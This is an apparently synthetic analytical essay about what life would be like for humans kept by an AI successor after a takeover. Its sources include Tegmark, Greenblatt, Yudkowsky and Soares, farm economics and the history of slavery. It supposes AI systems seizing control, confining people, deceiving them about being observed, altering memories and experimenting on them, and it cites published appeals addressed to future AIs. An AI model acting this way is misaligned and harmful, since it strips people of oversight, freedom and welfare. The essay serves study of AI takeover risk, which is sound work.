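# Kept for a Purpose: Human Welfare and Freedom if AI Successors Preserved Humanity Because It Was Useful

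## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI systems may one day replace humans as the most powerful agents on Earth. Some writers argue that humanity might survive this, because even systems with no fondness for people would have reasons to keep some alive. The systems could use people as a backup in case their own machinery failed, learn from them, or preserve them to show other powerful agents that the systems are safe to deal with. In this report, a *successor* is an AI system, or a group of them, that has taken over in this way, and a *keeper* is a successor that preserves some humans and controls their conditions. A keeper's reasons for preserving people determine only what serves the keeper, so it is a separate question how many people it would preserve and how well off and free they would be.

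Suppose a keeper maintains 40,000 people, its *kept population*, in a reserve the size of a small country. It has no definite use for them but thinks they might one day be useful. Food never runs short, the clinics cure nearly everything, violence is rare, and people marry whom they like. But nobody can leave or learn much about the outside world, and the keeper sets the number of births. No court hears complaints against it. If it found a way to get whatever it hopes to get from the residents that used fewer resources, nothing inside the reserve could make it keep maintaining them.

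These people have a great deal by the standards of most of human history. They lack numbers, with only about one of them for every 200,000 people alive today. The rest of what they lack is harder to identify. A resident who has never wished to travel may not feel confined by the fence at all, and it is not obvious whether the fence then deprives her of anything.

### Instrumental and final value

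The keeper values the 40,000 residents for what they might do for it. This is *instrumental value*, the value a thing has for what it brings about. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the contrast by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers reach something that is good in itself, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that. The keeper's reasons for valuing the residents end with whatever the keeper ultimately wants, not with the residents themselves.

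*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) separates two contrasts that philosophers had long merged by treating "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it for the sake of something else. The second is between value that a thing has in itself and value that it has because of its relations to other things. A thing can therefore be valuable as an end because of its relations to other things. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It may well be good for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it, and an identical pen from the same box would not have that value.

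So a successor could value humans because of their relation to it without valuing them as tools. It might treasure them as its makers, much as a museum treasures Lincoln's pen. It would then value humans for their own sake, even though its reason for doing so was a historical fact. The keeper of the reserve has no such attachment and would replace the residents with anything that did their job better.

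Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, amended Korsgaard's scheme by tying instrumental value to a thing's effects. Defining it as value "for the sake of something else" is too loose, because a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without using it for anything. Langton adds that a thing can have instrumental value before anyone notices, as penicillin did for millennia. A keeper with no definite use in mind is betting that humans have unnoticed value of this kind. The way a keeper values people also does not settle what they are worth. In another of Langton's examples, a schemer treats a person as a mere means to his plans, but this does not reduce her value.

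### Welfare and freedom

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain in good health, whose health is good for him even if we think it bad that he has it. A resident's welfare likewise depends on what is good for her, and her usefulness to the keeper counts only insofar as it affects her life. Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes well because of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge that count whether or not one wants them. Life in the reserve could go well on one account and badly on another.

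*Freedom* has several meanings, and residents under a keeper could be free in one sense but not in another. Non-interference is the absence of obstacles imposed by others, such as the fence. Autonomy is governing one's life by aims one has formed and can revise oneself, so it depends on what the residents can find out and imagine as well as on where they can walk. Non-domination is not being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere. A keeper that never interfered would still dominate its residents, because it could interfere whenever it chose.

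### Three reasons to keep humans

*Backup value* is how useful humans would be for restoring something if the successor's own systems failed. A fault that affected every machine at once might not affect people, and people built the first computers without using computers.

*Information value* is the usefulness of studying or learning from living humans. A successor might want to know how evolved minds behave, perhaps because it expects to meet others.

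*Signalling value* is the benefit a successor gets from sparing humans because doing so shows other agents how it behaves. Another AI or an alien civilisation might consider an AI a better partner if it had spared its makers when it had no need to than if it had wiped them out.

Several authors have written such arguments as messages to a future AI. Turchin (2021) collected around 40 of them in *Message to Any Future AI* and asked for more than human survival. Turchin argues that an AI should imitate a benevolent one because doing so would take only a millionth of its resources, and a millionth of a galaxy's energy is the output of 100,000 stars.

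Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) begin their letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, with *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. They argue that a successor will learn far more than it knows at the start and may discover an unforeseen use for humans, so it should not rush into killing them, which would be hard to undo. They then turn to what the successor's treatment of humans would signal to others. Other AIs might regard killing humans and seizing their possessions as a breach of property rights, and aliens might be able to tell survivors of the original humanity from recently made copies.

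Miller and colleagues ask that an AI determined to kill everyone at least make sure it can bring humans back. The request is sensible, but it also suggests that a stored recipe for humans might preserve nearly as much option value as humans themselves. A rejoinder with the same main title as their letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, argues against preserving humanity but concedes that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some people, though far fewer than are alive now. A reader who commented on the original letter doubted that any of its reasons would lead an AI to "maintain lives worth living".

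### Tegmark's zookeeper

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible aftermaths of the race to build AI at least as capable as humans. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI lets some people go on living, but they feel like exhibits in a zoo and are sometimes unhappy about what has become of them. Keeping them takes almost none of the AI's resources. It may want at least a minimal breeding population as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep endangered pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. Tegmark notes that people design today's zoos to maximise human happiness rather than panda happiness, and concludes that human life under a zookeeper AI would be less fulfilling than it could be.

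We cannot tell from the analogy how much less, because visitors may prefer to look at contented pandas. Three other scenarios in the book show what else an overwhelmingly powerful AI might do with the people in its care.

The benevolent dictator is an AI that runs the world by strict rules to maximise human happiness as it understands it. Poverty and disease are gone. The AI limits births, and everyone wears a device that can watch, sedate or execute them. Most people find their lives fulfilling, although some quietly want more say over their society. Many come to feel that a life without real challenges is pleasant but pointless.

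The protector god also aims at happiness, but it hides and intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their destiny. To stay hidden, it lets some preventable suffering happen. The gatekeeper wants only to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence, and it interferes as little as that goal permits. It might erase the memories of a researcher who came too close, but it would not stop people from causing great suffering or dying out.

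Tegmark compares three of these AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food and safety are near the bottom. The protector god attends to meaning and purpose, the dictator to education and fun, and the zookeeper only to bodily needs, safety and enough enrichment to keep the humans interesting to observe.

The scenarios are less tidy than the ranking. Tegmark calls Earth under the benevolent dictator a zoo too, though a highly enriched one that is great fun to live in. In a second version of the zookeeper scenario, the AI's designers meant well. They built it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it does so by confining them to a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs. So an AI whose goal is human happiness can still keep humans in a zoo. None of the twelve scenarios quite matches the reverse case of the 40,000 in the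 reserve, whose keeper gives them many of the comforts of life under the dictator, but for its own purposes.

### Whether a successor would keep anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that whatever a successor might use humans for, something else would work better. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if its taste were so peculiar that only humans would do, it would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the copies with few resources than by letting today's people go about their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares see "no real chance" that an AI that did keep humans would keep them healthy, happy and free.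 To do that, it would have to care about people directly, at least a little.

*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* is no more hopeful about an AI that conserved humans as people conserve nature. It observes that people conserve selectively, putting far more effort into pandas than giant earwigs, and that an AI with a similar drive might edit out of humans whatever it found abhorrent.

Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic about survival. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that keeping physical humans alive would probably slow a successor's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually command. A very slight motive might therefore be enough. The successor might care a little about people, or outsiders who care, such as aliens,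 might offer it something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive exists and suffices at around 70%. Such a motive could fail to protect people if rival AIs were racing one another, if the successor were very impatient, or if it never got round to so small a task.

Greenblatt then adds the deaths that a takeover itself might cause and the small chance that an AI would actively want people dead. The result is roughly a 25% chance of human extinction and an expected death toll of about half the people now alive, assuming that misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' intentions, has taken over. The notes present both figures as guesses. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%.

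Another critic of Greenblatt expects an outcome closer to all or nothing, arguing that people would fight back and that an AI able to kill half of humanity could usually kill the rest. This critic gives a 29% chance of either extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. Unlike Greenblatt's figure, this one is not conditional on a takeover. Grouping the two outcomes makes sense when counting deaths, but they are very different for the people in the remnant.

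Greenblatt's survivors might not live well either. According to Greenblatt, a successor with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans while it kept them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt's estimates count the people in the shelter as alive, but count as dead anyone whom the AI rewires, without informed consent, into an extremely different person.

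The two sides are closer than their odds suggest, because neither relies on humans being useful in themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have good lives only if an AI cared about them directly, and they doubt that it would. Greenblatt relies on the AI caring slightly about humans or being paid to spare them. Payment would give the AI an instrumental reason to spare people, but it would be offered because someone else cared about them.

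Suppose an AI successor does preserve some humans for its own purposes, however likely that is, and the arrangement lasts. What sort of life would those purposes require, permit or rule out for the humans it keeps?

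## Why care that serves the keeper stops short of what is good for the kept

Even a keeper with no fondness for its residents has reasons to look after them. Starving people make a poor backup, and an observer of sick people learns mostly about sickness. But these reasons run out at some point, and nothing guarantees that they last until the residents' lives are as good as they could be. The argument that they run out earlier goes like this:

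1. A keeper chooses how much care and freedom to give its residents so as to maximise their usefulness to it, minus what they cost and minus the risk they pose.
2. How well the residents' lives go matters to this choice only where it affects their usefulness. (Being calm and cooperative counts as useful.)
3. What is good for the residents overlaps with what makes them useful, but the two are not the same.
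4. So the keeper stops adding care once more of it no longer pays, withholds goods that add no usefulness, and does harm when the harm adds more usefulness than it costs.

A keeper that values people only for their usefulness satisfies the first two steps by definition. The argument still needs evidence of whether, and how far, welfare and usefulness diverge.

### The keeper's sums

Let *w* be the amount of care a resident gets and *f* the amount of freedom. The keeper chooses *w* and *f* to maximize *U − C − R*, where *U* is usefulness, *C* is cost and *R* is risk, all of which may depend on *w* and *f*. This sum does not include the resident's welfare.

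Suppose that *w* units of care make a resident worth 20√*w* to the keeper. Each unit adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 and the hundredth adds about 1. If every unit costs 2, the keeper adds care until *w* = 25, where the extra usefulness per unit, 10/√*w*, has fallen to 2. Usefulness is then 100 and cost is 50. Raising care to 36 would add 20 to usefulness and 22 to cost, so the keeper does not do it. Now suppose that the resident's life would keep improving until *w* reached 400. The keeper would still stop at 25, even if it knew this.

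The keeper gives more care when the cost per unit is lower. Reducing that cost from 2 to 1 raises care to *w* = 100.

Freedom can behave differently. Suppose that news of the outside world doesn't make the residents any more useful, but each unit of it adds 1 to the risk that they will cause trouble. The best amount for the keeper is then zero, even if the news takes no resources to supply.

The keeper weighs harms in the same calculation. If a painful yearly experiment on a resident gives the keeper 3 units of value and uses up 1, the keeper runs it unless the pain reduces her usefulness by more than 2 units.

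The residents' lives need not be bad. Twenty-five units of care might provide all the comforts of the reserve of 40,000 people. The keeper may also have a reason to allow some freedom, since people who organise their own work may keep up useful skills that people under constant orders lose. The argument shows only that the point where the keeper stops and the point where the residents' lives would be best depend on different facts, so the two would coincide only by luck.

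### Farm animals

People already keep livestock under a similar arrangement, and farmers often claim that it suits both sides because contented animals are productive. If they are right, the gap between usefulness and welfare might be small enough to ignore.

The agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) plots an animal's welfare against its productivity. The curve starts with an animal in the wild, which produces little for anyone. When people domesticate it, they feed and shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away, and both its productivity and its welfare rise. After a certain point, the farmer can get more out of the animal only by confining it more closely, controlling more of its life and driving its body harder, so its welfare falls as its productivity keeps rising. At the far end of the curve, the animal can't survive the strain and the system collapses.

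McInerney argues that if nobody minded how the animals fared, it would be rational to farm as close to that collapse as is prudent. Real farmers are held back because the law forbids treatment that society regards as cruel, and because many consumers and farmers are uncomfortable enough about the animals to give up some cheap food for their sake. Both restraints depend on people caring about animals for reasons other than their output. A keeper that valued its residents only for their use would feel no such discomfort and answer to no such law. Prudence would still give it a reason to keep some distance from collapse, but not to go back to the top of the curve.

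McInerney admits that nobody derived the curve from data, so it can't be used to measure how far apart the two points are. It is more useful for explaining people's habits. McInerney observes that people tell themselves they treat sick animals for the animals' good, but they leave some conditions untreated because the treatment is really for their own benefit. They castrate animals, confine them and choose their mates. Their concern for a farm animal drops sharply once its life has no further economic value, and they poison rats and possums, whose economic value is negative. If residents' risk to a keeper came to outweigh their usefulness, they would be in the same position as the rats.

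*Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) quantifies the conflict using an imaginary barn of 50 million square inches and assumptions that strongly favor the farmers. As each hen gets more space, her welfare and the number of eggs she lays both rise and then fall (a hen alone in a vast barn would be lonely), with a correlation of 0.99. Welfare peaks at about 170 square inches per hen and egg-laying at about 150. An owner who wanted each hen to lay as many eggs as possible would therefore give the hens almost ideal conditions.

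But the owner earns money from the barn as a whole, and so accepts poor performance from each hen in return for fitting in more hens. With eggs at 10 cents each and hens at $1 a year, the formulas that Lusk and Norwood use give these results:

| | Best for each hen's welfare | Most eggs per hen | Most profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space per hen (square inches) | 170 | 150 | 25 |
| Hens in the barn | 298,000 | 333,000 | 1.97 million |
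| Eggs per hen per year | 345 | 350 | 108 |
| Welfare per hen (% of its peak) | 100 | 99 | 28 |
| Yearly profit | $10 million | $11 million | $19 million |

The figures are hypothetical, and Lusk and Norwood warn that the gap on real farms may be smaller. Their point survives smaller numbers, however. Happy hens really do lay more eggs in this barn, and the most profitable hens are still miserable, because the owner is not trying to maximise eggs per hen. They add that the same reasoning covers bedding, labour, medicine and anything else that costs money. A keeper would likewise want the most usefulness from whatever it set aside for people, which need not mean the most usefulness from each person. (How many people it would want is another matter, and it might well prefer a few to a crowd.)

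The zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins is more hopeful about the overlap between what serves the keeper and what is good for the animals. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* (Dawkins, 2016) lists seven ways good treatment pays. Fewer animals die, they need less medicine and resist disease better, their meat is better, and they pass fewer infections to people. Farm staff are happier, and some customers will pay more. For example, straw bedding helps prevent foot disorders in cows and pays for itself, and in one experiment lambs given ramps and straw to enjoy put on more weight than lambs without them.

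The higher prices and happier staff depend on humans who like to see animals treated well, so they would give an AI keeper no reason to treat humans well, but the other five benefits could. A superintelligence would presumably find many more cases than farmers have where good treatment benefits the keeper, including some where an apparent luxury turned out to keep people healthy. This is a good reason to expect a keeper's care to go well beyond food and shelter. Such care would still fall short of what is good for the kept, and Dawkins does not claim otherwise. Packing in more chickens raises returns even though more of them go lame, and breeding cows for more milk has made them lamer, less fertile and shorter-lived. Where better treatment brings the owner nothing, there is no financial case for it, and Dawkins presents the financial arguments as a support for ethical ones, not a replacement.

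### A superintelligence that taxes

People, unlike hens, can refuse to work, and they may do so if an owner takes too much from them. The economist Henry Thompson thinks this would protect humans even from a superintelligence that placed no value on their welfare. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines one that needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own and produce the zinc. No government can punish it, and the humans have nowhere to flee.

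The AI could plunder. It would then get a large haul *S* in the first year and a small amount *s* in every later year, because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. Or it could tax, taking a moderate amount *T* every year and leaving people enough to make work worth their while. Which is better depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. With δ = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% as much as the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

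δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the AI's discounted loss next year from plundering today, and the right side is its gain today. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to it and plundering 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110, so it plunders. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. That seems plausible for a successor with no rivals, but less so for one racing others to seize resources.

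A patient AI might even limit its own power. If people expect it to seize whatever they build, they will build less, so it might gain by committing to a fixed tax rate or to due process before it takes anything. Its self-interest would then give people some security against arbitrary power, which the residents of the reserve lack.

The security has limits, even on Thompson's assumptions. People do best when the AI trades with them, but it never does, because it gains more by taxing them. The formula also treats *T* as fixed, whereas an AI that sets the tax would presumably raise it until the loss of output outweighed the extra revenue, leaving people with just enough to keep them working.

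Thompson extends the reasoning to slavery, describing a "rational slave-owner" that would give its human property healthcare, food and education if this maximised what it could extract over the long run. Because torture makes people less productive, Thompson concludes that the owner's self-interest protects them from "gratuitous cruelty". But it would not protect them from cruelty that raised output, since that would not be gratuitous.

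The more serious difficulty is that the shield protects people only if they make something the AI wants. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that they would. Even an AI that was better than humans at producing zinc might leave the job to them, because its computing power would be worth more on other problems. But this shows only that people who are going to be there anyway are more useful employed than idle. Their zinc might still be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they use, and a simple machine might be able to do the mining instead.

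The 40,000 in the reserve make nothing that their keeper wants. Suppose the reserve's land and materials are worth 100 to it, so that *S* is 100, while *T* and *s* are both zero. The condition becomes 100δ ≥ 100, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy, so even a very patient keeper clears the reserve. If having humans in store is worth 1 a year to it as insurance, it keeps them if δ is at least 0.99. A patient enough keeper would then spare them, but for a reason that does much less for how they live. Zinc miners can stop mining when the AI takes too much, but the residents can't easily withhold insurance that they provide by being alive and fit for the purpose. Thompson also suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did to them, but the residents have nothing to bribe it with.

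### American slavery

The history of slavery in the United States is a test of how far self-interest protects people from those who own them. Owners had money tied up in the people they held and, over the long run, a stake in their health. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that these incentives led planters, whom they portrayed as shrewd businessmen, to feed their workers well, encourage stable families because these were profitable, and rely on rewards more than previously thought. They claimed that the material conditions of enslaved people compared favourably with those of free industrial workers at the time, and that a typical field hand received about 90% of the income he produced over his life.

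*Time on the Cross* drew furious criticism, which Weiss recounts in a review essay. Richard Sutch tried to reproduce the book's findings on food and treatment and reported so many errors that he judged it a failure. Herbert Gutman attacked its figure of 0.7 whippings per worker per year, which came from a single plantation, and recalculated that a whipping took place there every four and a half days on average. Gutman's figure covers the whole plantation, so the two are closer than they sound, but his may be more relevant because a whipping also frightens everyone who sees it.

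Fogel and Engerman claimed that planters used force as they used rewards, to get the most output at the lowest cost. The keeper's calculations would lead it to do much the same, which is hardly reassuring. The economist Chris Blattman (2014), drawing on research into child labour in industrial Britain and child soldiers in Uganda, notes that violence works better on people who have very poor alternatives and are easy to control. A kept population would have no alternatives, and a superintelligence could control it very easily.

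The most telling evidence comes from the growth of enslaved children. After Congress banned the import of enslaved people from Africa, ships carrying enslaved people along the American coast had to list each person's age, sex and height. In *A Peculiar Population*, the economic historian Richard Steckel (1986) used these lists to reconstruct how the children grew, since a child's height reflects food, illness and work. He found that working adults were remarkably well fed but young children were very badly fed. Fogel and Engerman had been largely right about the workers' food but had missed how poorly the children were fed.

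According to Steckel (1985), in *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, the average enslaved three-year-old was no taller than the 0.2 centile of modern standards, meaning that at least 998 in 1,000 modern children of that age would have been taller. Children in the slums of twentieth-century Lagos were taller for their age. Enslaved girls were at only about centile 1 by age 12, but reached about centile 21 by 17 and about centile 28 as adults. They caught up this much while doing heavy field work, which would normally have slowed their growth, so their food must have improved a great deal when they started work at around age ten.

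Steckel then asked whether feeding the children properly would have paid. Pork, the main source of the protein they lacked, cost 7 cents a pound wholesale in New Orleans. If their diet supplied half the protein they needed, the missing pork would have cost about 1 cent a day for a toddler and 1.6 cents for a child of eight. The owner's return on this investment in a taller and stronger worker would have been −1.7% a year, against about 10% on the purchase price of an enslaved person. Even when Steckel assumed a smaller shortage of protein, half as many deaths and an earlier start to work, the return reached only 4.5%.

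Owners may not have done this arithmetic. Many believed that cornbread, hominy and fat were the right food for small children, and doctors did little to correct them. Heights on a shipping list also don't record what anyone ate. But other explanations of the pattern are weak. It appears in every region of the South, and the deaths of the smallest children can account for less than 1% of the later catching up. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, used lists covering some 146,000 people to follow children's growth from year to year, and found some evidence that owners changed the balance of food and work in response to lasting changes in prices. This is roughly how a keeper would move from *w* = 25 to *w* = 100 and back.

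Babies fared still worse. Steckel's widely known estimate is that between 300 and 350 of every 1,000 enslaved infants died in their first year. The economic historian Jesse McDevitt-Irwin regards this as guesswork, because Steckel inferred birth weights from children's heights and deaths from birth weights. McDevitt-Irwin's *US Infant Mortality under Slavery and after Emancipation* instead estimates mortality from the ratio of girls to boys among young children in the census. Baby girls survive hardship better than baby boys, so heavy infant mortality leaves more girls than boys. By this method, about 300 in 1,000 enslaved infants died, compared with fewer than 100 in 1,000 white infants. After emancipation the figure for black infants fell to about 200, even though income per person in the South dropped sharply in the same period. The ratio also reflects mothers' health, because stress on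 pregnant women reduces the number of boys born.

The fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that an owner's self-interest protects what he owns. Owners lost property when a baby died, yet babies were more likely to survive once nobody owned them. Their mothers' work seems to explain much of the difference. Plantation records show women picking cotton until about a week before giving birth and returning to nearly full output within a month. Steckel estimated that on five cotton plantations 10% of babies born in the worst six months of the year died within a month, against 3.7% of those born in the best six, and he traced much of the difference to hard labour at planting and harvest. Cotton was worth money at once, while a baby would not repay its keep for many years, if it lived. Fogel later accepted that owners had overworked pregnant women so badly that infant deaths reached extraordinary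 levels, and in 1989 he and Engerman acknowledged that children had been the main victims of malnutrition.

In a 1995 survey that Weiss reports, nearly all economists and historians accepted the claim in *Time on the Cross* that slavery was profitable, but 58% of the historians and 42% of the economists rejected its claim about slaves' material conditions.

Meanwhile the enslaved population grew quickly. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, it would have numbered 186,000 in 1800 if it had followed the same course as those in the West Indies. Instead it numbered more than a million, and it quadrupled over the next sixty years. It was growing about as fast as the native-born white population, although its infants were three or four times as likely to die. A keeper could accurately report that a population was growing, and we would still know very little about how the people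 in it lived.

The comparison with a keeper is loose. Planters wanted labour, and they knew little about nutrition. A keeper that wanted a healthy breeding population might feed children better than anyone else, and a superintelligence would not think that cornbread was enough for a three-year-old. What carries over is that the same owners, on the same plantations, looked after people well at the ages when this paid and badly at the ages when it didn't. Better knowledge would have helped them find more care that paid. It would not have given them a reason to provide the rest. (People can also object to being owned however well they eat, but that is a complaint about freedom more than about care.)

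### What if care costs almost nothing?

A planter had to buy pork to feed the people he enslaved, but a superintelligence might be able to look after people with a share of its resources too small to notice. Turchin's appeal to a future AI relies on this idea, and Greenblatt's estimate of the resources needed seems to support it. If they are right, it is unclear why such a rich keeper would be stingy.

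The toy case supports the objector only because usefulness in it, 20√*w*, never stops rising with care. If care costs 0.5 per unit, the keeper provides *w* = 400, which is all the care that can do the resident any good, and at a cost of 0.1 it provides 10,000. But most kinds of usefulness probably do stop rising. Suppose a resident's usefulness levels off at *w* = 144, when she is healthy and skilled enough for the keeper's purpose. The keeper then provides 144 at any cost below about 0.83 per unit, and making care cheaper doesn't raise that amount. The other 256 units would still benefit her, but the keeper has no reason to supply them, however little they cost, because they wouldn't make her more useful.

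Some things that are good for people may be of no use to their keeper. Treating a ninety-year-old's arthritis would take few resources, but a keeper that cared only about usefulness would have no reason to do it if she were of no use and her pain upset nobody useful. Owners also weigh an expense against what else they could do with the money. A planter who could afford to own a hundred people could afford another cent's worth of pork a day for each child, but he might still choose to invest the money where it earned more. Similarly, a successor that was still expanding quickly might gain more by investing resources elsewhere than by spending them on its residents.

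Lower costs can even make the kept worse off. In Lusk and Norwood's barn, the most profitable amount of space per hen depends on what it costs to keep a hen. If that cost falls from $1 to 25 cents, the most profitable space falls from about 25 square inches to 13, because adding another hen has become cheaper. The owner spends the saving on more hens, and each of them is worse off. We can't tell whether a keeper would be in a similar position, but lower costs clearly do not always lead to better lives.

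Freedom is a harder case for the objector, because risk limits how much of it the keeper allows. Suppose an amount *f* of freedom is worth 4√*f* to the keeper and carries a risk of 2*f*. If each unit also costs 2 to provide, the keeper allows *f* = 0.25. If providing it costs nothing, the keeper allows only *f* = 1, because beyond that point the added risk outweighs the added use. If freedom has no use and carries any risk, the best amount for the keeper is still zero.

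A superintelligence may have almost nothing to fear from humans, but it could still restrict them. It would gain very little by doing so, but it would also need very little effort, since guarding people would be as easy for it as feeding them. The keeper's choice would then depend on whether the gain outweighed the effort, and if a freedom was of no use to it, even a slight risk could be enough reason to take that freedom away. It might also not bother, in which case the residents would be free until something drew its attention to them.

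The objection becomes much stronger if the keeper cares about its residents a little for their own sake. A weak concern for their welfare, which would make no difference when care took many resources, could be enough to take them to *w* = 400 once care took almost none. Greenblatt mostly relies on this sort of motive. McInerney similarly argues that the most intensive farms could make their animals' lives appreciably better by giving up relatively little output. But the improvement would then depend on the keeper's fondness for its residents, which a keeper that valued them only for their use would not have.

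## What backup, information and signalling each require of human lives

What an AI keeper looks after in human lives will depend on what it wants people for, just as cotton planters fed the people they enslaved well at the ages when they could pick cotton. If it wants a backup, it has a reason to teach people to repair power lines. If it wants to study them, it may prefer that they never learn about power lines. If it wants to impress other agents, it may not care whether people know about power lines, as long as the power is working when those agents look.

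For each purpose, we can ask what people would need to be able to do, what the keeper would have to stop them from doing, and what it would have no reason to decide for them.

### Backup

Suppose a solar storm or a fault in the keeper's code shuts down every machine it runs. The residents of the reserve now have to stay alive, work out what has gone wrong and fix it. If the keeper's machines grow their food and run their clinics, many residents will die soon after the machines stop. A keeper that wanted a backup would have to let them farm, treat the sick and generate electricity for themselves in ordinary times, since people lose skills they never practise. It would also want several settlements far apart, with little traffic between them, so that one disaster or epidemic couldn't kill everyone.

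The residents would also have to want to restart the keeper after it failed, even though its failure would be their one chance to be rid of it. They could repair the power station and leave the keeper's own computers switched off.

In 2025 a writer called A. Nobody tried to solve this problem in *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in which the last humans are caretakers of a superintelligence's machinery. The AI keeps as few of them as it can, because each one uses resources and a small group is easier to watch and condition. It also keeps them happy. People who have only known comfort, and who believe that it all comes from the AI, will repair the AI to save themselves. Within a few generations, A. Nobody thinks, they would police one another and couldn't imagine living differently. They would do real but not exhausting work, and the AI would decide who had children,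 perhaps granting permission as a reward for good service. (A. Nobody expects the control of births to cause the most trouble, since governments that tried it have met resentment and revolt.)

The AI in the essay avoids rewiring people to be obedient, because that might leave them unable to improvise in an emergency. But conditioning could do the same damage more slowly. As A. Nobody admits, an AI that went too far might remove so much autonomy that the caretakers became useless. A commenter calls this the "autonomy paradox", in which people obedient enough to be safe may no longer be able to solve the problems they are there to solve.

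A worse weakness for the keeper, also on A. Nobody's list, is that some caretakers might start thinking for themselves during a communications blackout and notice that the AI is not all-powerful. A blackout is exactly the sort of emergency the keeper has them for, so their conditioning could fail just when it mattered. Relying on dependence would be no better, because residents who need the keeper more will be keener to restore it but less able to survive until they have.

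A keeper might try to avoid the paradox by drilling people in fixed procedures. That would work for failures it could foresee, but it could build machines to handle those. People are more likely to add something when nobody foresaw the failure, and for that they need a broad education and the habit of acting without orders. The keeper could still try to confine that habit to technical matters, since someone can be a resourceful engineer and know nothing of history or politics. It could encourage people to argue about engineering but punish them for arguing about the keeper. Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could stop curiosity about technical questions from spreading to other subjects.

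A. Nobody calls the essay "a little weak" and expects extinction rather than this scenario. The essay has no evidence about how people kept as a backup would behave. Still, any keeper that wanted a human backup, however unlikely, would face the conflict between competence and control. The commenter proposed a compromise of several clusters of people with different degrees of autonomy, so that if one rebelled or lost its skills, another might not. Under this arrangement, which A. Nobody accepted as an improvement, a resident's freedom would depend on which cluster she was born into.

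A keeper that wanted only a backup would have little reason to care about the residents' music, their religion or whom they married, unless these affected their work or loyalty.

### Watching people and experimenting on them

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he suggested that a "maximally curious" AI would be good for humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. How they fare depends largely on what the scientist wants to know. A biologist studying how flies behave in an orchard has to leave them there, but one studying what a gene does may have to disable it.

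*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* makes a hopeful case that an AI should watch people without interfering. It treats learning as compression, which means finding a short description of a large amount of data. A simulation only unpacks a description the AI already has, so the AI can't learn new patterns from it. New patterns have to come from the outside world, and human civilisation is the richest known source of them. An AI that may one day meet a rival in space will want as many patterns as it can get. If it interfered with people, it would find traces of itself in the data, much as a language model does when it trains on text that another model wrote. If it left them alone, they might never learn that it had escaped their control.

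Such an observer wouldn't confine people or set the number of births. But a strict observer wouldn't help them either, because curing malaria would also change the record. If the observer wanted to know how a species comes to build AI, to predict what aliens might be like, it would want people to keep living much as their ancestors did, with short lives and wars.

The keeper would also have a reason to deceive people. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and a society that knows a superintelligence owns the planet is no longer an ordinary human society. The generation that lived through an open takeover would know about it, so the keeper would have to stop them from telling their children or alter their memories. Either would interfere heavily with people the policy was supposed to leave alone.

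Watching also can't always show what causes what. Suppose the keeper notices that people in remote villages write more songs. Remoteness might cause the songs, or musical people might prefer remote places. To find out, the keeper could take 200 similar villages, pick 100 by lot and cut their roads. The other 100 would be the control group, showing what would have happened anyway. The keeper could study hunger, grief or the loss of a language the same way. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical curious AI that lets half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers for comparison, or that keeps people in tanks and pokes them to see what happens.

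A commenter on the compression argument doubted that a happy society left to itself was the best source of novelty a superintelligence could devise, and suggested that it might get more from people toiling in "the creativity salt mines" or from an engineered species. The reply was that interference contaminates the data. That is true if the keeper wants to know what people do when left alone, but it has to interfere if it wants to know how they respond to deliberate disruption, such as someone cutting a road.

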